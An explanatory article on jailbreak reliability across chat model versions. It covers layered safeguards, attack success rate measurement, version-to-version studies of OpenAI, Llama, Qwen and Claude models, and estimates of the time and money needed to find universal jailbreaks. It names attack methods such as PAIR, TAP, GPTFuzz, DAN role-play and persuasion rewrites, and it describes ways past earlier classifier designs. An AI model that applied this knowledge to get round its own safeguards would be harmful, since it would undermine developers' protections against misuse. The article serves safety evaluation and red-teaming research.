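# How reliably jailbreaks work across versions of chat models, and what follows for testers and users

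## Jailbreaks, safeguards and model versions

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a chat model to do something its developer has tried to prevent. Chat models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude will discuss almost anything, but their developers restrict a small range of content, such as detailed help with biological weapons or with breaking into computer systems. People have looked for ways around these restrictions since chat models became public, some to test the restrictions and some to misuse the models. Whether a jailbreak that worked once will work again matters to both groups and to anyone who reads published test results. This is often unclear because developers keep changing the models and their safeguards, and may do so without changing the model name that users see.

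Whether something counts as a jailbreak depends on what the developer meant to restrict. Most chat products use a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Suppose a shop tells its assistant to keep those instructions secret, and a customer talks the assistant into reciting them. This is a jailbreak, though it does little more than embarrass the shop. Getting Claude to recite Anthropic's own system prompt would hardly count as one, because Anthropic publishes those prompts and does not try to stop the model from revealing them.

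### Where the restrictions sit

A safeguard is any measure that restricts what users can get from a model, and developers combine several of them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published before the release of its model Astra, lists refusals trained into the model, safety classifiers around it, and detection of misuse after the fact. Anthropic uses the same layers and adds access controls, which limit who may use a model.

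The first safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on examples of requests it should decline. The resulting restriction is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and has no exact boundary. The model learns to decline requests that resemble the examples, so a jailbreak succeeds against this layer when it puts a forbidden request in a form that the training did not cover.

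A safety classifier is a separate model, usually a smaller one, that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as forbidden. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic's classifiers have developed. An earlier design used one classifier for the user's request and another for the answer, and the second checked the answer without the request. Testers got past it with answers that looked innocent on their own. The team then tried a single classifier that checks the request and then the answer as the model writes it, using the whole conversation as context. Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of computation, so a later version added a less demanding first check, which passed only about a tenth of the traffic on to the larger classifier. The final system also reads signals from inside the chat model. In a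 trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the earlier design.

Classifiers can block harmless requests or let harmful ones through, and developers choose which error they prefer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company gave the model Claude Fable 5 a "safety margin" by setting its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. A jailbreak can therefore get past the classifiers without unlocking anything dangerous, and Anthropic regards this as minor. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behavior. The company worries most about a universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of forbidden requests to the same model.

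Providers also monitor accounts across conversations. They look for patterns of misuse and can ban the people responsible or tighten the other layers of protection for one user. OpenAI warns that if its systems flag many recent requests from an account as risky, it can run extra checks on every request from that account, even those unrelated to security or biology. The checks are temporary, but new flagged activity prolongs them. Astra also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk.

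### How a model changes under its users

A new generation is the largest change, because the developer trains a different model, and earlier jailbreaks may fail against it. For example, on OpenAI's own set of jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. But a new generation is not automatically more resistant. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found almost no relation between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, safeguards are strong mostly where a company has put effort into them. An old jailbreak can also start working again, since new training may cover some forms of request better than the previous training did and others worse. OpenAI therefore retests jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that its safeguards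 still stop them.

Within a generation, developers release snapshots, which are fixed versions of a model that a customer can request by exact name, often one that contains a date. An alias is a more general name that the provider can point to a new snapshot at any time. Before February 16, 2024, a program that asked OpenAI for "gpt-3.5-turbo" got a snapshot from June 2023; afterwards it got one from January 2024. A tester who used the alias before and after the switch might have reported results from two models as if they came from one. Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) record this switch in *Robustness Over Time* and add that OpenAI announces updates by email but has made some without notice. They also tested several model families across versions and found that updates do not consistently make models harder to attack.

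The model behind an alias still changes often. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists new snapshots for "chat-latest" on May 5, May 28, June 24 and August 6, 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the May 28 change as an improvement in style and quality, and the model kept the name GPT-5.5 Instant. That description doesn't mention safeguards, but a prompt that depended on the old model's behavior could still stop working.

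Model names can also mislead. In Anthropic's older scheme, "claude-sonnet-4-5" was an alias, which Anthropic typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release. "claude-sonnet-4-6" looks like the same kind of name but is a fixed snapshot, because the company dropped dates from its model names with that generation. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the parameters behind such a name never change, but it may still alter the classifiers around the model, the router that directs requests, and the procedure that picks each next word of an answer.

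A model's classifiers can change while the model stays the same, as happened with Fable 5. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon reported a way past its safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In August the company loosened a different classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the rules for biology and retrained the classifier on them, which cut the number of biology requests that the system diverted by about 85% in tests. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally reacts to harmful content, but a looser classifier can let through a prompt that the stricter one stopped, so a jailbreak that failed in July may work in August. The update reached Anthropic's own apps and platform on August 6, with the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow,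 so for a while two people could send the same prompt to the same model and meet different classifiers.

The system prompt can also change. When tests showed that Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, Anthropic dealt with much of the problem by rewriting the system prompt in its claude.ai app. Anyone who tests the model without that prompt is testing something slightly different from what the app's users get.

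Sometimes the model that answers is not the one the user chose. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, sent suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. Blocked requests to Fable 5 go to a model from Anthropic's Opus line. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, which is for developers who use the service through their own programs, the response names the model that produced it. Once a conversation has fallen back, however, later requests in it can go straight to the substitute for about an hour, without a new attempt on Fable 5 and without the marker that shows a handover in the text. A tester who overlooks the model name could record a successful jailbreak of Fable 5 when an Opus model wrote the answer. If the substitute declines, the tester could also mistakenly conclude that the prompt no longer works on Fable 5.

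Testers can tell when a safeguard visibly hands over a request, but if it weakens an answer without announcing it, they cannot easily tell a restriction from a lack of ability. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, highlighted a passage in Anthropic's launch documents on measures that limited Fable 5's effectiveness on requests for help with building advanced language models. Anthropic's current developer documentation lists such requests among those that can trigger an explicit refusal.

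Outside testers also cannot rerun a test on a model once the company has retired it, and OpenAI regularly retires older models, according to its *Deprecations* page. Open-weight models are the exception. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can keep an unchanging copy and easily repeat an experiment on it. However, a developer who learns of a jailbreak cannot repair the copies already in circulation, as the UK AI Security Institute points out.

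### Counting successes

Researchers usually summarize a test of a jailbreak in one number, the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = successful answers ÷ forbidden requests tried

If an attack obtains a successful answer to 30 out of 100 forbidden requests, its attack success rate (ASR) is 30%. The difficulty is deciding which answers count as successful. The judge that sorts them may be a person, a list of telltale words or another model.

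Cunningham and colleagues gave their testers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and used models to judge the answers. For each question, a model wrote a rubric listing the points a full answer would contain, and further model calls checked how many of those points an answer covered. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as much as an answer from a model without safeguards. The team classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions, so an attack that failed on two, with an ASR of 75%, would still qualify.

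Two careful judges using the same rubric could still disagree about a borderline answer. The judge's instructions in the earlier paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), set a minimum number of topics that an answer must cover, and also require a judgment about whether an incomplete answer makes significant progress.

People disagree more about whether a jailbreak worked when they define success differently. After the release of Fable 5, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots as proof of getting useful information on sensitive topics from the model. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. The screenshots might therefore add to the attack success rate (ASR) under a loose standard, but not under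 Anthropic's.

Other figures look like an ASR but measure something else. OpenAI's 91.5% is a refusal rate, so Astra did not refuse 8.5% of requests. Some of those answers may still be wrong or useless, so the ASR under a strict judge could be lower than 8.5%. Cunningham and colleagues report how many serious vulnerabilities their testers found per thousand queries. For the older classifiers, the rate was about 0.019 (13 in 695,000). This rate includes the failed queries made while searching for a jailbreak, and an attack that took tens of thousands of them to find may work well once somebody has it.

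### Four meanings of "reliable"

People who call a jailbreak reliable may mean that the same prompt works again on the same model. Chat models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed on the next attempt. A single ASR doesn't show how consistently an attack works on each request. A rate of 30% could mean that the attack always works on 30 requests out of 100 and never on the rest, or that it works on each of the 100 about three times in ten. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity gives a technique a lower ease-of-use score if it needs many retries.

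They may also mean that the jailbreak works on other tasks. Companies have concentrated their defenses on biological misuse, and the UK AI Security Institute found that jailbreaks for other kinds of requests to the same model were often much easier to find. Calling a jailbreak "universal" doesn't establish which tasks it works on, because the word's scope varies. Cunningham and colleagues use it for a technique that works on most of the target questions in one field, so a universal jailbreak for chemistry and biology may not work for fraud.

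Whether a jailbreak still works on the next version is separate from how often it works and on how many tasks. A prompt could work every time and on every task, and still fail the day after a classifier update.

The last meaning concerns other testers, who may send the same words from an account with a different history, through a different cloud service or with different permissions. OpenAI offers approved security professionals two aliases, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and its *Models* page describes the first as a route to general-purpose models "with safeguards for defensive cybersecurity work". An answer obtained that way is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer would get. A failure to repeat someone's result is also hard to interpret until both testers have compared their accounts, dates and settings.

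Which of these meanings matters depends on who is asking. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute pose as attackers to find weaknesses that companies can fix, so they need to know whether a repair holds in the next version. By late 2025 they had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. Academics need results that other laboratories can repeat. An ordinary user whose harmless question about a lab result is blocked by an overcautious classifier may only care about getting that one answer. A criminal who wants help with a long series of tasks needs a jailbreak that works repeatedly and on many kinds of request. Providers' terms generally forbid all of them to bypass safeguards, though some companies invite reports of jailbreaks. In mid-2026, Anthropic opened a program for security researchers to submit jailbreaks they find in Fable 5.

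## The same attacks tested on successive versions

Researchers can test whether jailbreaks still work after an update by running the same attacks on the old and new versions of a model. The comparison is fair only if the forbidden questions and the judge also stay the same. Most jailbreak studies cover a single version of each model, so such comparisons are rare, and many of the models compared are now old. Attack success rates (ASRs) often fell from one version to the next, but some updates raised them.

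### Early tests of ChatGPT

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou sent the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%. When the team put the questions inside a known jailbreak prompt, GPT-4 answered 78% of them in March and 31% in June, so the update made the jailbreak much less effective but didn't stop it. These figures count direct answers and don't measure how useful the answers were.

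The June snapshot of GPT-4 was also worse at following ordinary instructions, such as a request to answer in a certain format. A jailbreak prompt is a set of instructions, so part of the drop in its success rate could come from this loss of ability rather than from better safeguards.

Public jailbreak prompts could stay in use for a long time. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 of them from four online platforms. Some had an attack success rate of 95% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days, and OpenAI had still not stopped it despite working against such prompts during that time. It may not have worked on every model version in between, though. The attacks also changed along with the models, as 28 user accounts kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days.

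### Ten snapshots from OpenAI

The study by Liu and colleagues, published in March 2026, is much larger. It covers ten OpenAI snapshots from June 2023 to November 2024, as well as several generations of two open-weight families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The team took its questions from the Forbidden Question set, a varied collection of requests that chat models should refuse, and used three automated attacks:

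- GPTFuzz starts with jailbreak templates that people wrote and changes them at random.
- PAIR uses an attacker model, which reads the target's answers and rewrites its prompt to get further.
- TAP also uses an attacker model, but follows several lines of rewriting at once and drops the weak ones.

GPT-4 judged the responses. The team ran each test three times and set the OpenAI models to a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from their choice of words. Liu and colleagues report how often each model resisted, and the table converts their averages into ASRs, rounded to whole percentages. The last column shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to a forbidden question without any attack.

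| Snapshot | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 86% | 75% | 71% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 44% | 64% | 61% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 75% | 77% | 71% | 3% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 79% | 50% | 38% | 46% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 66% | 45% | 31% | 9% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 46% | 32% | 21% | 15% |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 86% | 37% | 28% | 31% |
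| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 78% | 89% | 79% | 46% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 54% | 78% | 73% | 32% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 45% | 78% | 65% | 28% |

The GPT-3.5 snapshot from November 2023 resisted all three attacks best. Its successor, from January 2024, lost most of that gain and was about as vulnerable to PAIR and TAP as the June 2023 snapshot. When the alias switched to a newer snapshot in February 2024, it skipped the November one, so programs that used the alias never received the most resistant version.

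Liu and colleagues suspect that new safety systems explain the November result, because OpenAI announced some at the time, without details. They also found that this snapshot was by far the worst of the three at other tasks. It correctly labeled sentences as positive or negative 19% of the time, against 87% for the June snapshot and 74% for the January one, and it often ignored the requested answer format. The team guesses that the safety systems harmed its other abilities. But a model that follows instructions badly may be harder to jailbreak for that reason alone.

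GPT-4 became more resistant in two successive updates and then less resistant in April 2024, when the ASR of GPTFuzz rose from 46% to 86%. GPT-4o improved under all three attacks between May and November 2024. Liu and colleagues expected this improvement because jailbreaks were a prominent topic that year and OpenAI had good reason to work on them. But the first GPT-4o snapshot was far weaker than the last GPT-4 snapshot against PAIR (89% compared with 37%) and TAP (79% compared with 28%). GPT-4o was still weaker against both attacks after two further updates, so customers who switched to it from GPT-4 got a model that was easier to jailbreak with PAIR and TAP.

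An attack can make a harmful answer less likely. The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 46% of plain questions, but to only 38% when TAP rewrote them. Perhaps the attack's elaborate wording triggered refusals more often than the plain questions did.

### Llama and Qwen

The results for open-weight models were just as mixed. Among the largest Llama chat models, PAIR's attack success rate fell from 58% on Llama 2 to 50% on Llama 3, while TAP's rose from 43% to 53%. Several other Llama models in the study are base models, which continue a text but were not trained as chat assistants. They "resisted" nearly all plain questions, probably because they wrote nothing useful rather than because they refused.

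In the Qwen family, newer models gave far fewer harmful answers to plain questions but did not consistently resist attacks better. The largest Qwen1.5 model gave harmful answers to 78% of plain questions, compared with 8% for the Qwen2.5 model of the same size. Between the same two models, GPTFuzz's success rate fell from 91% to 76%, but PAIR's rose from 65% to 85% and TAP's from 64% to 79%. A tester who sent only plain questions would have judged the newer model far safer, even though PAIR and TAP worked better on it.

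### Changes that nobody announces

Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every week from late January 2024 to look for changes that OpenAI might make without notice. The results for GPT-4 hardly changed, but those for GPT-3.5 shifted in the week of the February alias switch, which shows that regular tests can detect such a change from outside.

But these weekly tests did not include jailbreaks. The team had time only for classification tasks, some with slightly altered wording meant to mislead the model. The tests therefore don't show whether jailbreaks became more or less successful between announced updates. A developer could also change how a model handles forbidden requests without changing its accuracy on classification.

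### How large a difference has to be

Some differences between versions are due to chance, because a test uses a limited number of questions. Suppose an attack succeeds on 30 out of 100 forbidden questions with one version and on 20 out of 100 with the next. The ASR has dropped by 10 percentage points. If the two sets of questions are separate random samples, a common approximation for the 95% interval of the difference is:

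(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions. In the example, the interval is 0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.0021 + 0.0016), or about −2 to 22 percentage points. The new version might therefore be much more resistant, equally resistant, or slightly less resistant. If the true rates are 30% and 20%, a tester needs about 290 questions per version for an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero.

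Testers can estimate the difference more precisely by using the same questions on both versions and comparing the results question by question. Say 18 questions succeed on both versions, 12 only on the old one and 2 only on the new one. The totals are still 30 and 20, but the interval for the difference is about 3 to 17 points, which excludes zero. This is because questions that gave the same result on both versions no longer add uncertainty. Readers can do this calculation only if the researchers publish the result for each question, not just the totals.

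By this standard, the largest changes Liu and colleagues found are clearly real. With 100 questions per version, the fall from 86% to 44% for GPT-3.5 under GPTFuzz would have a margin of error of about 12 points. The fall from 73% to 65% for GPT-4o under TAP is less certain, because even with 200 separate questions per version, the interval for the change would include zero. The three repeated runs mostly differed by only a few points, but they don't remove this uncertainty, because they all used the same questions and so can't show how a model would do on others.

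A study that makes many comparisons is also more likely to find a difference by chance. Of 20 comparisons between equally resistant versions, about one will have a 95% interval that excludes zero. A single surprising rise or fall in a large table is therefore weaker evidence than a change that appears under several attacks.

### Old prompts on newer models

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results than Liu and colleagues do. The team tested 11 jailbreak methods on four Llama models and eight of OpenAI's GPT models, using a judge that counts an answer as a success only if it fully meets the original request. ASRs generally fell in newer models, most clearly between models of the same family. The team attributes the decline to better safety training.

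However, the study's design favors this result. For methods that need a model to develop the attack, the researchers used Llama 2 or GPT-4o mini, then sent the finished prompts to all 12 models. A prompt tuned to an old model may fail on a new one even if a small change would make it work again. The experiment is good evidence that old prompts lose their effect, but weaker evidence that newer models would resist attacks adapted to them.

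The team also used only 60 questions per method, so an ASR of 50% for one method on one model is uncertain by about 13 points either way. Trends across many methods and models are more reliable. Smaller models sometimes had lower ASRs than larger ones because they could not follow complicated jailbreak instructions, which supports the suspicion that some apparent resistance is a lack of ability.

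Huang and colleagues also tested the instructions that Liu and colleagues gave their judge. On 330 answers without an open refusal, a judge with these instructions found almost all the real successes, but only 24% of the answers it counted as successes were real successes. The attack success rates in the table of OpenAI snapshots are therefore probably too high. The comparison between versions is less affected, because the same judge scored every version.

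### Three Claude models

Nicola Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models and found that the newest was the least resistant to jailbreaks. The models were Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which has no connection with Anthropic. The test used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud to child safety. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

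Two of the attacks were run in full on all three models, for 15,652 attempts per model. In TAP, the attacker model adapts its prompts to the target's answers. In the other attack, the attacker model rewrites the request once to make it persuasive, without access to the target's responses.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
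| ASR, TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| ASR, persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| ASR among answered attempts, TAP | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| ASR among answered attempts, persuasion | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Sampling error cannot explain the 5.5-point gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, because the simple formula gives a margin of only about half a point. Fable 5 also did best whether Franco required one vote out of five or all five. The order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 changes with the number of votes required, and Opus 4.8 is the weakest of the three at one or two votes.

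Much of Fable 5's advantage under TAP came from answering less often. It returned nothing in 44% of attempts, and an empty response cannot count as a successful attack. Among the attempts that got an answer, TAP succeeded about as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8. Under persuasion, the large gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 remains when empty responses are excluded.

It is not entirely clear which safeguards were active. Franco sent requests from a program through a hosted service, without the system prompts, output filters and monitoring of finished products, which would have made real attacks less successful. But Anthropic's classifiers can also block requests to Fable 5 from outside programs, so some of the empty responses may have come from a classifier rather than the model refusing. If so, part of the change between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 could reflect different classifier settings.

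The comparison also has a flaw that a larger sample would not fix. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models, with a newer attacker model. A better attacker could have raised the ASR even if Fable 5.1 were no weaker than Fable 5. Franco argues that the newer attacker can't fully explain the results, because the two attackers are similar in size and origin, and a better one would have raised the ASR about equally for both attacks. A better attacker also shouldn't lower the ASR, yet TAP's ASR on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1.

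These arguments help but leave room for doubt. Persuasion gives the attacker model a single try without feedback, so its results may depend more on how well that model writes than TAP's do. Franco also says the gap between the two Fable models under TAP disappears among answered attempts, but the study's own figures are 9.7% and 12.1%. Testing Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would resolve the doubt, but Franco has not done so. Franco considers the direction of the change well supported but its exact size uncertain.

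Resistance varies widely between kinds of request, which an overall ranking doesn't show. When attackers used persuasion, the attack success rate for requests about crime and economic harm rose from 0.5% for Fable 5 to 15.7% for Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 was much less resistant than both Fable models on cybersecurity. Fable 5, the most resistant model overall, did worst of the three on misinformation, where 21.7% of attempts succeeded. A company that uses a model for one purpose would learn more from the results for that kind of request than from the overall result.

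The ASRs for the Claude models are lower than the 65% that TAP achieved on the last GPT-4o snapshot, but the difference does not measure how much more resistant the Claude models are, because the tests used different questions, judges and attacker models.

### Why an old attack fails

When an old attack fails on a new version, the developer may have blocked that particular prompt or made the model more resistant in general. OpenAI seems to have blocked particular prompts in a family of role-play prompts called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) found that older DAN prompts succeeded less often than newer ones, and attributes this to OpenAI's efforts to block the pattern. But the newest DAN prompt worked in all 200 attempts, so anyone who retested only the old prompts would have overestimated the improvement.

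The Claude results suggest that developers have since blocked whole types of attack. Franco also tried ready-made disguises on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, such as encoding the request or wrapping it in a fixed role-play. These succeeded in at most 0.2% of nearly 47,000 attempts on each model. Attacks that a model wrote anew for each request did better, which fits the finding by Huang and colleagues that prewritten prompts lose their effect. The two studies therefore disagree less than their headline results suggest, because newer models can resist the attacks of a few years ago while newly written attacks still succeed.

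It is harder to tell whether Liu and colleagues measured fixes for specific attacks or general resistance, because they describe their method in two ways. In their general account, they make prompts with the help of other models and then try them on each version. In their account of the jailbreaks, the attacker model revises its prompts using the target's answers. A falling attack success rate is better evidence of general resistance in the second case, because the attack could adapt. They leave the distinction between the two kinds of progress to future work.

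Safety training can help against several attacks at once. In one experiment, a small Qwen2 model trained on about 20,000 examples made for this purpose became more resistant to all three attacks, but worse at three of the classification tasks. Developers who train a model to resist jailbreaks may therefore need to check that it still performs well on ordinary tasks.

A filter that blocks too much can also stop old jailbreaks. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024), a study of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, reports that some of them worked on Google's Gemini Pro on February 14, 2024. A week later, Gemini blocked some of these cases, but it also refused harmless requests to describe something in a romantic way. The researchers suspected that Google had noticed the attacks. However, they had used the API for the first test and the public website for the second, so the results may have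 differed because the two products had different safeguards.

To separate these explanations, testers can let the attack adapt to the new version and try new wordings that the developer is unlikely to have seen. If these also fail, the model has probably become more resistant in general. Harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones show whether the model now refuses too much, and ordinary tasks show whether it has become worse at following instructions. An automated attack can miss a jailbreak that a skilled person would find, so some testers also measure how long experts need to break each version.

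## The time and money needed to break a model

The time or money an attacker needs to find a new jailbreak can serve as a measure of a model's resistance. The UK AI Security Institute reports hours of expert work in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimated the price of jailbreaking four leading models. Both found very large differences between models, but the figures depend heavily on the attacker and their tools.

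### Hours of expert work

The institute's testers search for a universal jailbreak and record how long it takes them to find one. They have eventually succeeded against every system, so models differ in how long this takes but hardly at all in the attack success rate (ASR) of the finished jailbreak.

The report compares two leading systems that came out six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. Breaking the first took 10 minutes of expert time, because a publicly known attack still worked on it. Breaking the second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, because the testers had to develop a new attack. The two finished attacks worked about equally well, so their attack success rates would have shown little difference between the systems.

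This result compares only two systems, and only on requests about biological misuse, which companies defend especially heavily. The institute doesn't name the systems or indicate whether they came from the same company. But the UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes a 40-fold improvement "between model generations", which makes the result sound more general than it is.

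Luck also affects how long a search takes. Suppose that testers have the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute they search. If two models are equally hard to break, the probability that the second search takes at least r times as long as the first is:

P = 1 / (1 + r)

For r = 40, the chance is 1 in 41, or about 5% if we count gaps that large in either direction. Luck alone probably doesn't explain the gap, but the true ratio could be far from 40. Real searches are also less regular than this, since testers try the attacks they know first and learn as they go. If nobody had published the attack that broke the first system, the testers might have needed hours to break that system too.

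### Kinds of request, providers and open weights

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives approximate times for other comparisons. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, called time to a jailbreak a "pretty rough metric".

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological requests | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests compared with biological ones | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
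| Recent models from different providers, biological requests | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

Public evidence about jailbreaks seems contradictory partly because models are better protected against some kinds of request than others. A developer can truthfully report that a new model is robust against biological misuse, while people on social media quickly post other harmful answers from it. A classifier built for biology may not block requests on other topics. Protection can be uneven even within one category, and the institute found that some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

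Open-weight models are quick to break because anyone who has the parameters can cheaply undo the refusal training and run the model without the developer's classifiers. According to the published summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. But the institute's experts broke some closed models about as quickly, because either the provider's defenses were weaker or the requests concerned a less protected topic.

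Attackers can sometimes reuse an existing jailbreak instead of searching for a new one. In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), a public jailbreak for the previous model worked unchanged, and attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time.

### Effort or capability

More capable models were, on average, only slightly more resistant to attacks in a public competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with their resistance to the competition's attacks to test whether smarter models would recognize and refuse attacks, as people in the field had once hoped. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

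The competition was separate from the timed tests and covered many kinds of harmful request. The institute used the average success rate of selected attacks instead of the time needed to find one. GPQA is also an imperfect measure of capability, and errors in either measure would make the link look weaker than it is.

The institute therefore credits strong safeguards mostly to the companies' effort. The gap between biology and other topics is better evidence for this than the correlation, because the same model, with the same general capability, took 5 hours to break on biology and 10 minutes outside it. The largest improvements also came after companies introduced classifiers, new kinds of safety training and faster repairs. A more capable model can be easier to attack if it can interpret something that the weaker classifier monitoring it cannot.

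However, the institute did not measure the companies' effort directly. It also notes that some topics are easier to defend because they have few harmless uses, so a developer can block more requests without annoying ordinary users. This may explain part of the gap between biology and other topics.

Defensive work can be very expensive. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which would take a single chip about 80 years.

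### The price of a reliable jailbreak

Unlike the institute's report, FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares companies by name. The researchers tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 with 360 harmful requests in five fields: cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear and explosive threats.

The team collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The text of each attack did not change in response to the model's answers.

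The team counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one field. Testing every combination on all the requests would have cost too much, so the team tested in three stages, separately for each model and field:

1. Every combination faced 8 requests and had to succeed on at least 4.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests and had to succeed on at least 12.
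3. The remaining combinations faced all 72 requests in the field and had to succeed on at least 54.

The first stage alone took 60,000 attempts per model. It probably missed few good attacks, since a jailbreak that works on three quarters of requests has only about a 3% chance of failing that stage.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 | Spending per jailbreak found at random |
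|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Judging by the prices, the random search cost about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experience made a large difference. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of those the expert chose. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2% and 46%.

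The team first tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning level, which limits how much a model works through a request before answering, and the other two models at a high level. Since more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, this difference cannot explain why Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better.

An attacker who doesn't care which model answers can pick the one that takes the least time and money to break. Strong safeguards on the most capable models can still be useful, because they delay the point when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. This delay, which the institute calls an "adaptation buffer", gives governments and others time to prepare.

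### How the price depends on the calculation

The simplest price, total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, has a weakness. An attacker may need only one jailbreak, and 60 variations on the same idea are not as useful as 60 different ideas. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what an attacker would spend to find the first one:

expected cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried

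An attacker tries more candidates when few attacks work or when the successful ones closely resemble each other. The number of attempts per candidate depends on how carefully the attacker checks that a jailbreak is reliable. The table shows the resulting estimates. It omits biology, where no random combination was universal for any of the four models.

| Model | Attacker who screens candidates first | Attacker who fully tests every candidate |
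|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 to $206 | $719 to $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 to $581 | $1,900 to $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The models rank in the same order under each method, but Gemini 3.1 Pro costs less than $300 to break only under the simplest one. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), uses the simplest method's figures. Its $58 for Grok 4.5 is the average cost of an attack that works in at least one field, but the announcement presents it as the cost of an attack that works in every field. The team found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5. The announcement also gives cyberattacks as Grok 4.5's weakest field, at $24, but in the estimates for an attacker who screens first, cyberattacks are the most expensive of the four fields in which the model broke.

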